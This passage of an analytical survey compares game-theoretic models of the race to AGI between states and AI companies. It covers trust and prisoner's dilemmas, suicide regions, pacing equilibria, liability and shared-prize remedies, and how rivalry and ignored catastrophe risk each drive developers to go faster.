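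With five rivals, the figures fall to about 4% and 32%. This is the opposite of the usual result in the 2013 model, where extra teams make it less likely that any one team's carelessness will matter. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers itself whether or not it wins. Extra rivals only make it less likely that a slightly looser restriction will beat them all. (This holds as long as winning is worth no more than a catastrophe would cost.)

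### The dispute over states

People who want the United States to race usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. They think whoever controls AGI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 forecast that the survival of the free world would be at stake.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. The institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and warned that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

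In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent the racing view with payoffs in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They first lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race would raise the risk of losing control of AI, of someone using it to seize power, and of a preventive war. Racing is still the best choice whatever the other side does.

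Their second change, which matters more, is to lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They doubt that building AGI first would bring domination, since a small lead may not be enough and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centres. They conclude that with this lower payoff, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

With these numbers, though, racing is never worse than holding back, and better if the rival races (1 rather than 0). A state with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. This problem comes from the order of the payoffs, which is the only thing Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look at. They could have made a stronger case from their own argument. If the winner probably can't dominate the loser, a state that holds back alone should also get more than 0. If it got more than 1, restraint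 would be the best reply even to a rival that raced.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue more directly that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They think the race is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back along with its rival than race alone, so cooperation is in each state's own interest. They cite a 1978 article on the security dilemma by the political scientist Robert Jervis. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies one framework to both working hours and AI governance, also cites Jervis, but for a situation where each state has a reason to arm whatever the others do. Jervis's theory can support both views because it doesn't specify how much each state gains or loses from each outcome.

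Roussel and colleagues credit Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with combining both games in one model. In that model, a state's best strategy depends on what it earns along the way and on its beliefs about the costs and how soon AGI will arrive. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be to change the game. Two states each choose to pause or race. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the harm from that outcome, C, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

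For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part, their formulas make racing the best choice, whatever the other state does, when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 the states are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each does best to pause whatever the other does. If luck matters twice as much, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, there can be a range of C in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, much like the gamble that Stafford and colleagues describe.

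Human extinction would easily be nine times as bad as winning is good, yet Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates. One likely reason is that governments don't believe the risk is as high as 15%. If a state thought it could get the same head start at a 1% risk, the thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 38 and 171. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing opinion polls, open letters and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But a government can sign such a declaration without slowing its AI development.

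Their model also depends on an all-or-nothing choice, which they defend as the way governments decide. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let states reduce safety by degrees. When states in that model know each other's capabilities, there is only one equilibrium, so trust cannot affect which equilibrium they reach.

In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, a state whose rival is racing does best to race too. If the rival holds back, racing alone is still the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual restraint is better in a trust dilemma. In the two-developer example, a lone racer gains an extra 50 if all goes well and takes a 10% risk of losing L and the prize, so restraint is better once L is above 400. With a 1% risk, L would have to be above 4,900. Those who favour racing think the extra prize is enormous or the risk small, and their opponents think the reverse. Racing may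 also do harm through war, even if the AI works perfectly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that one state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. This is a better argument than their payoff table, because when L is very large, even a small chance that the rival will hold back can justify restraint. The argument is less useful to a company that can already see several others racing.

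For that company, the answer depends on how the dangers combine. If the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone, as in Polborn's model, a company that merely keeps pace with it adds no risk, so fear of catastrophe will not slow it down. If each system separately carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, a second racer raises the total from 10% to 19%. In the two-developer example, holding back is then the best response even to a rival that races, provided L is above 450. Roussel and colleagues' model falls between these cases. When the states are evenly matched and luck plays a small role, the first to race adds about 12 percentage points of risk and the second adds fewer than 3.

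## Why the size of the disaster may or may not matter

David Tan's model of the AI race (published December 2025, revised May 2026) covers the case where a developer adds no risk by racing. In his model, the size of the disaster does not affect whether a rival launches. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, greater danger makes it easier for two selfish firms to hold back.

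### A loss that cancels out

Tan mostly has the United States and China in mind. Each can deploy AGI, and whichever does so first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and is worth V in total, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe, and each rival loses D. The leader can therefore expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

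and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower launched nothing, but it loses just as much in a catastrophe. Subtracting its payoff from the leader's gives

(1 − 2S)πV − I

and D has disappeared. Leading beats following whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], which we can call the racing threshold.

Even when leading is better than following, the leader expects a net gain only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. This break-even threshold does rise with D. The table shows both thresholds when the winner takes everything (S = 0), a launch costs 1 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The last column gives the threshold that would be best for the two rivals combined. Counting anyone else's losses would raise that threshold further.

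| Loss to each rival, D | Racing threshold | Break-even threshold | Best for both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the range between the racing threshold and the break-even threshold the "suicide region". Suppose AGI is worth 3. When D is 10, the leader can expect −0.6 and the follower −2, so each would rather lead, although both would get 0 if neither launched. When D is 100, the leader can expect −18.6 and the follower −20. Leading is better by 1.4 in both cases. The worse catastrophe widens the suicide region from 2.5 to 25 without making anyone less willing to launch. (Tan's Proposition 3 has a sign slip here. It describes the racing threshold minus the break-even threshold as growing with D, but that difference shrinks. The gap that widens is the break-even threshold minus the racing threshold.)

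The chance of a disaster still has some effect. If the system had only a 40% chance of being safe, the racing threshold would double to 2.5 because a failed launch wins no prize. The lives lost do not contribute to this increase.

Tan makes the same argument without the algebra in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He writes that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But in a winner-takes-all race, he argues, Washington and Beijing could both understand that the technology is unsafe and still launch it, because each is more afraid that the other will launch first.

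*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### The contrast with nuclear weapons

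Fear of mutual destruction may have kept nuclear powers from attacking each other, and one might hope that it would restrain AI rivals too. Tan argues that it won't. In his version of a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike survives, so waiting is worth about zero. A first strike costs I and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, which wins V. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Striking is worthwhile only if

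V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π

This threshold rises with D, and it rises faster when retaliation is more certain. With a cost of 1 and D at 10, the threshold is 3.75 if a first strike has an 80% chance of success and 100 if it has a 10% chance. Holding back in the AI race doesn't give a state the same safety, because its rival's AI system could kill its people as surely as its own system could. In the Lowy Institute article, Tan calls mutually assured destruction in this race "merely a baseline condition".

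When S = 0, though, the nuclear formula is identical to the break-even formula for AI. The two cases differ only in that Tan assumes nobody strikes if a nuclear state waits, whereas an AI developer's rival launches if the developer waits.

He attributes the difference to retaliation: a nuclear state can strike back after an attack, which gives its enemy a reason to wait too, while a follower may be unable to do anything to a leader that already has AGI. Still, his conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless, not on any property of shared disaster. A government convinced that missiles were coming whatever it did would also gain little by waiting, and an AI developer would gain a great deal by waiting if its rival would wait too.

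### Developers who think they are safer

The loss cancels only if the two systems are equally safe. Suppose instead that a developer puts the chance of its own system being safe at π₁ and its rival's at π₂. With no share for the follower, the advantage of leading becomes

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, its racing threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.625 when D is 10, and to zero when D is 20. When D is 100, the developer would launch even if AGI were worth nothing to it, because it believes going first cuts the chance of an enormous loss by five percentage points.

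The size of the disaster matters here too, but a larger one pushes developers to go faster. Tan sees the saviour premium in Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding xAI, which he presented as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors. Going first does reduce the danger if a developer's system really is safer and its rival really is about to launch, but two rivals cannot both be right that their own system is the safer one.

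Under the same formula, a larger disaster should restrain a developer that thinks its rival is safer. If it gives its own system a 75% chance of being safe and its rival's 80%, its racing threshold rises from 2 when D is 10 to 8 when D is 100. The fear of catastrophe would then work as Barnett says it does. Shulman's remark about self-serving bias suggests that few developers think their rivals are safer.

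Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race. It might convince everyone that D is larger than they had thought, but D doesn't affect the racing threshold, and a larger D would give developers who trust themselves more than their rivals a stronger reason to go first. He allows that a warning shot could help if it led governments to change the rewards and penalties. It could also help by persuading developers that their own systems are less safe than they had believed, a possibility his argument leaves out.

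### Liability and a shared prize

One of Tan's remedies is a penalty, F, that only the leader would pay, and only if it deployed an unsafe system. When S = 0, the penalty changes a developer's racing threshold to [I + (1 − π)F]/π. If F is twice D, this equals the threshold that is best for the two rivals together. For D = 10, a penalty of 20 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25.

Since there might be no court left to collect this money after a disaster, Tan wants developers to put it in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before they deploy. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. He accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule would be most useful for severe accidents that people survive. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat.

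The calculation depends on certifiers being able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, because the developer pays only when its system is unsafe. Someone must also hold the deposit. A government could demand one from a company, but it is hard to see who could demand one from the United States or China.

His other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize. With D at 10, a 40% share raises the racing threshold to 6.25. It also raises the break-even threshold to 6.25, because the leader keeps only 60%, so the suicide region closes. With D at 100, closing the region takes a share of almost 49%. At 50%, a developer has no reason to go first, since the follower gets the same prize without paying for the launch.

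Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to share the gains from AGI. This suits a prize of money, but power over the other side is much harder to share, and a winner who gained it might have little reason to honour the agreement.

He adds that rivals need to be able to verify each other's progress. A leader that could see its rival was years away from AGI could wait until a launch was worthwhile in its own right. But near the end of the race, a laggard that could see it was about to lose might launch something unsafe, much like the gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model. Tan therefore wants verification to come with a shared prize, so that the laggard has less to fear from losing.

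### Two firms that can change their speed

In Tan's model, the rivals make a single decision about a launch. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed, g, which is below full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the gap.

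After a firm pauses, the hazard remains until safety measures catch up with its existing technology. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of losses to society.

Before any catastrophe, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

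e^(αA − βB)

so α measures how much its own progress helps it and β how much its rival's progress hurts it. Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, or about 2.7-fold in one unit of time. If both pace at the speed of safety, profits grow at half that rate. If a firm that is ahead paces while its rival races, its profits don't grow at all, because the rival's progress cancels out its own.

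Subtracting the hazard from the growth rate of profits makes these outcomes comparable. The result is the growth rate of expected profits, which accounts for the chance that a catastrophe has ended them. The table assumes the hazard is constant above the safety level.

| Hazard when racing | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
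| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At a hazard of 0.25, both firms do better by racing than by pacing together. At 0.75, both would do better by pacing together, but a leader would do worse by pacing alone than by racing. At 1.5, the leader does better by pacing than by racing, even if it paces alone. The outcome changes at hazards of 0.5 and 1.

The general rule uses what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. If the hazard stayed constant at this value, an endless race starting from the safety level would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard. Their main theorem has three regions.

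| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

These results concern strategies that depend only on the two firms' current capabilities and the safety level. "Only racing" means that the firms cannot keep pacing together indefinitely, because either could do better by racing, whatever the other did. "Only pacing" means that racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that was ahead would prefer to slow to the speed of safety for a while.

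Firms that care only about profit will race at any hazard below 0.5. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of catastrophe in the time it takes racing firms' profits to grow 2.7-fold. The two cutoffs, 0.5 and 1, are lower when safety advances faster, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. At g = 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. More patient firms are also easier to restrain when the hazard rises during the race, because they give more weight to the greater danger later on.

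### Stuck in a race at moderate danger

Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in a trust dilemma, like the two developers in the earlier example when L was 600. A firm's gain from slowing down depends on what its rival does next.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is exactly at the safety level and slightly ahead of the other. The leader could pace until its rival catches up, keeping both firms safe for a short time, and they would stay safe if the rival then paced too. If the rival always races, the danger returns as soon as it catches up, and the leader has given up its lead for only a brief period of safety. In that case, the leader's payoff is 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits if it races immediately and 0.3396 if it paces first. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing.

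Even in the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to give up its lead. It slows down or stops, sometimes after sprinting a little further, and waits while the firm behind races to catch up. A company that thinks of its lead as its main protection would find this hard to accept.

The firms also have to slow down early enough. If capability is already far above the safety level, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of slow growth during which the danger continues. Firms following the pacing strategy then race forever. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations, two level firms wait only if safety would catch up within about 0.085 units of time, which is less than a tenth of the time racing would take to multiply their profits by 2.7. So a danger large enough to make the firms pace from the start may not be large enough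 to make them stop after they have overshot.

### What rivals cannot see

A firm can adjust its pace in response to its rival only if it knows what the rival is doing. Companies usually have more capable models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, nobody outside the firm can see the model, and it produces no profit and poses no danger.

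A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can gain a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before the rival notices. The rival may then start racing, but it won't recover the lost ground. When the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, firms will keep pacing only if the lag is short enough to make secret racing unprofitable.

With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, rising to 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can be an equilibrium however long the lag is. The firms can therefore trust each other on less information when the danger is greater. Racing remains possible at every lag and hazard level, so openness allows pacing but does not guarantee it.

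Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators work inside them. There is some precedent for this. The evaluation organisation METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But Fudenberg and Koh's model requires each firm to learn promptly that a rival has sped up, and this access falls far short of that. An assessment every few months might come too late to prevent a firm from speeding up in secret.

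*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related race in which a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes from pushing the technology further rather than from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, there is a limit to how far they will go, provided the danger eventually outweighs the gain from moving ahead alone. At that limit, a firm can stop, confident that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, in which case a catastrophe is certain.

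The firms in *Racing to Ruin* may also suspect that their rival is the kind that never stops. With little trust, they race to ruin in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they could either stop immediately or race endlessly. In that middle range, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave two companies with moderate trust each waiting for the other to stop.

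### Why the models disagree

Tan's model makes the loss from a catastrophe larger while holding its probability constant, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's raises the hazard and always sets the loss at the whole of a firm's future profits. Fudenberg and Koh's remark about social losses implies that a larger loss would also favour pacing, so this difference doesn't explain the disagreement.

The more important difference is what happens when one side waits. In Tan's comparison, waiting means becoming the follower, and a follower by definition has a rival that has launched. A small change to his model shows how much depends on this. Let q be the chance that the rival launches if the developer waits, and suppose that both get 0 if nobody launches. With no share for the follower, launching is worthwhile if V is above

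[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D]/π

This is Tan's racing threshold when q is 1, in which case D drops out, and the break-even threshold when q is 0. The table uses the same cost and chance of safety as before.

| Chance that the rival launches if you wait | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 1.28 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 26.25 | 251.25 |

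The loss cancels completely only if the rival is certain to launch. Otherwise, a large enough loss restrains the developer, as in the two-developer example. Tan's result is a good approximation when D is modest and the rival is nearly certain to launch, but a poor one when the loss is as large as most people would consider human extinction. D is limited for a developer that counts only its own life and fortune, so Tan's result may describe a selfish developer better than one who cares about humanity.

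The cancellation also requires that waiting does not improve safety. Tan's equations include a learning curve, in which the chance of a safe system after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ). But when he compares leading with following, he gives both the same amount of research. If λ is 0.4, four years of research leave about a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a fifth year cuts it to about 13.5%. If a developer's restraint persuaded its rival to wait for that fifth year, the delay would reduce each developer's expected loss by about 6.7 at D = 100, even if the rival was certain to launch eventually. This reduction would appear in an analysis of the best time to launch, which Tan leaves for future work.

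In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm in front sets the level of danger for both. When it pauses, safety gets closer to the frontier, and everyone is safer until the rival catches up. If a firm is behind, or level with a rival that will never slow down, pausing would reduce its profits without reducing the hazard, because the rival would advance the frontier at full speed anyway. In both models, a firm in that position should race however great the danger is.

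Tan's model describes the real contest only if a rival can launch almost immediately and is willing to do so whatever the developer does. The rival's system must also be about as safe as the developer's, and the winner must take nearly everything. These conditions might hold in the last weeks of a race between two governments that have stopped talking. They are less likely to hold for companies that are still years from AGI and can see most of what their rivals release. Tan argues that his result extends to any number of rivals. More rivals would strengthen his case, because a developer that waits would be more likely to find that at least one of them had launched.

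Fudenberg and Koh's model applies only if one firm leads by enough that its own pace matters, and a rival would soon notice a slowdown and respond to it. If the second company is three months behind and keeps going, a complete pause by the leader gains about three months. Their main results also cover only two firms. With five, the leader would need to expect every firm that could catch up to hold back too. Safety research also has to keep advancing while the firms wait. If researchers can learn what they need only by studying more capable AI systems, as in the cases where Bostrom finds it best to pause late, an early pause would achieve less than the model suggests.

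The source of the danger also matters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a more capable one. Pausing research stops the danger from training immediately, while the danger from existing models continues and shrinks only as safety knowledge improves. Even a short pause therefore achieves more when more of the danger comes from training. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes only the danger from what firms already have, and *Racing to Ruin* includes only the danger from going further. Gan's main scenario gives the two dangers equal weight, but he assumed that split and did not measure it.

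*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own, and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. If they are sincere, they believe the effective hazard is above the lowest region, where firms would rather race than pace together. But this doesn't show whether they see themselves in Tan's suicide region or stuck at moderate danger, because firms in either position would want both sides to stop.

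*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, this is correct only if companies can hide their progress long enough to benefit from racing in secret. If each company can promptly see what the others are doing, the problem is a trust dilemma instead, and a company that visibly slows down gives its rivals a reason to slow down too.

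## How much speed comes from ignored risk and how much from rivalry

Rivalry may be only part of the reason an AI company goes too fast. Even if there were nothing to win by finishing first, each developer would ignore the danger that its speed creates for everyone else. Gan built a model that separates these two causes and quantifies each.

In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so a slower developer has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Cutting the capability share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff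 period by only about four months, from 18 to about 22.

A catastrophe in any one developer's system destroys what all three developers own. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth 3B. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level.

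### The value of a month

Delay gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. The value of a month, V, is the net hazard that one more month of delay removes. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%.

When all three developers spend 50% on research, the hazard over the whole period adds up to 1.39, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^−1.39). V is then about 0.083. If all three took one more month, the total hazard would fall to about 1.30 and the chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

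Delay has a cost too, so V has to clear a hurdle. Under a common rule, the developers slow down together and nobody's odds of winning change. Each gives up only r, the value it loses by receiving its money a month later, and in return they get the whole of V. More delay is worthwhile for them if

V ≥ r

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.

Now suppose that each of N developers chooses alone, but a lottery decides who gets the prize. A developer that waits another month still gives up r, but it lowers the total hazard by only V/N, because the other systems carry the rest. Its rivals become safer too, which it ignores. It waits only if V/N is at least r, so the hurdle is

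V ≥ Nr

or 0.75% a month for three developers.

When the prize depends on speed, waiting also costs a developer some of its chance of winning. With three level developers, one month's delay cuts that chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B. Each developer can expect to end up with 2B (its own business plus a one-in-three chance of 3B), so this is a loss of 2.5%. The general formula for the loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, here one half. Adding r and multiplying by N gives the hurdle for racing developers:

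V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, of which 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from ignored hazard and 7.5 from the contest. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

### Removing one cause at a time

In Gan's main scenario, V rises as developers put more into research. They keep adding research until V reaches the hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race. Gan calculates where they would stop in four cases. (The 37 months in the table comes from applying his formula for the finishing date.)

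| Case | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but no hazard ignored | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A developer with nothing to lose in a catastrophe would put as much computing power as it could into research, which is 95% after safety. If all three developers did so, the takeoff period would last 14.6 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. Sharing the risk lowers that chance to 12% when speed wins no prize, but only to 75% when it does. So in this scenario, fear for their own stakes restrains selfish developers very strongly, but competition for the prize cancels most of that effect.

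The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. If he first makes each developer count the harm to its rivals, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The two shares average 65%.

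The shares depend on which cause is removed first, because the two causes multiply each other. Rivalry raises each developer's gain from finishing a month earlier from 0.25% to 2.75%. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so slowing down benefits it only if that hazard exceeds three times the gain. Removing either cause therefore also removes much of the other's effect, and neither order is the correct one.

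### When the danger is lower

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A month of delay is then worth only 1.7% at the racing speed, and about 1 percentage point of that comes from rivalry. A common rule would lower the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of the earlier 69. Rivalry accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is 44%, so ignored risk is the larger cause.

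If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, the contest isn't needed to explain the race. At a 10% risk, a month is worth 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% hurdle for three developers with no contest, so they would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize for speed. By the same arithmetic, if the risk is below about 4%, even a common rule that served the developers' joint interests would let them go at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh also find that low danger leads to racing, though the firms in their model race to increase profits.

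In Gan's model every developer knows the true risk, but a real developer can act only on its own estimate. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10%, though the surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, so the figures are not directly comparable. Suppose three developers believe the risk is 8% when it is really 75%. In this model they would race even with no prize for speed, and correcting their belief would slow them down a great deal. Gan's method would still attribute most of their speed to rivalry, because it assumes they know the risk is 75% and calculates how large a reward would make them race anyway. It would therefore not detect the cause Barnett proposes, which is that developers race because they disagree about the danger.

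### Where the numbers come from

Gan assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on research, then chooses the κ (how strongly a head start affects the prize) that makes 50% their best choice. He did not measure κ. Discounting and ignored hazard supply 0.75 of the hurdle's 8.3 percentage points, so the contest has to supply the other 7.5. Gan acknowledges that this method largely fixes the contest's share in advance. The 7.5 points are best read as everything that discounting and ignored hazard cannot explain, which could include misjudged risk or a founder's wish for glory.

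The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also treats them as a scenario. The direction of his result is more reliable than the numbers, because racing developers face a higher hurdle than a common rule whenever a head start has value. But if the contest were half as decisive, the developers would spend 8% on research and the risk would be 49%, and if it were twice as decisive, they would spend 95% and the risk would be 81%.

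The fit also fails when the takeoff is short. With an 18-month takeoff and research at 50%, a month's delay lowers the danger by about 10.8% through extra safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6% through longer exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the same total danger falls within half the time, so the increase from longer exposure rises to 6.4%, while the gain in knowledge barely changes. Below about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% the best choice. A developer would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as possible. If κ stays at 0.075, the developers race at the 95% limit. A takeoff this short is plausible, since the median forecasts that Gan cites for the takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months.

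The model counts only the developers' losses, so its common rule is best for three companies rather than for the world. Counting the public's losses could make ignored risk a larger part of the explanation. If a developer gave catastrophe 33 times the weight its own stake justifies, and gave the benefits of speed no extra weight, its hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 0.25%, the same as under the common rule, even though it was still racing. Losses to eight billion people would easily justify that much weight. Ignored risk is therefore a small part of Gan's hurdle partly because he counts only the risk to other developers that each one ignores.

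The payoffs also leave out customer revenue. Developers in the model lose no income when they take computing power away from customers, even at the 95% limit, where they serve none. A real company needs that revenue to pay for its chips, so the model probably makes the fastest races too easy to sustain.

### More developers in the race

With two developers, the hurdle in Gan's model is 5.0% a month, and they spend 11% on research. The hurdle is 8.3% with three developers and 10.6% with four, which takes them to the 95% limit. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. Each extra developer adds a rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the hazard that each is responsible for.

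These figures assume that the same total hazard is spread over more systems as developers are added, so an extra developer creates no danger by itself. If each system instead carries a fixed hazard, the part of the hurdle that comes from rivalry peaks at three developers, and adding a fourth may lead them all to slow down a little. The total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five, because more systems can fail.

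*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also finds that splitting the industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Its model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas each new developer in Gan's model brings its own computing power. The result is more credible because two different models support it, though both assume that finishing first is worth a great deal.

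Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that AGI always arrives sooner when each firm has more resources, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

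They are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm can do. If a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, they find, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. They also see a case for a publicly supported AI project that puts safety first, partly because it would encourage private firms to be more careful.

### One developer holds back

In Gan's model, when one developer slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They now have a better chance of winning. If the prize is most of what they hope to own, they have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from a further lead, so they slow down. If the prize is small compared with their existing businesses, the closer contest between them matters more, so they speed up. With three developers, the dividing line for small changes is a prize worth three times each developer's existing business, which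 is exactly what Gan assumes.

Larger changes by one developer slow its rivals in his main scenario, but not by much. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three had to follow the same limit.

Under Gan's payoff formula, the developer that holds back ends up about a fifth worse off than if it had kept racing. Its chance of the prize falls to about 1%, which outweighs its better odds of survival. Its two rivals end up more than twice as well off. Under a common rule, each of the three could expect more than three times what it would get from racing. Developers in this position therefore have good reason to want a rule and to dislike going first. A voluntary pledge by all of them would not hold, because each could gain by speeding up again.

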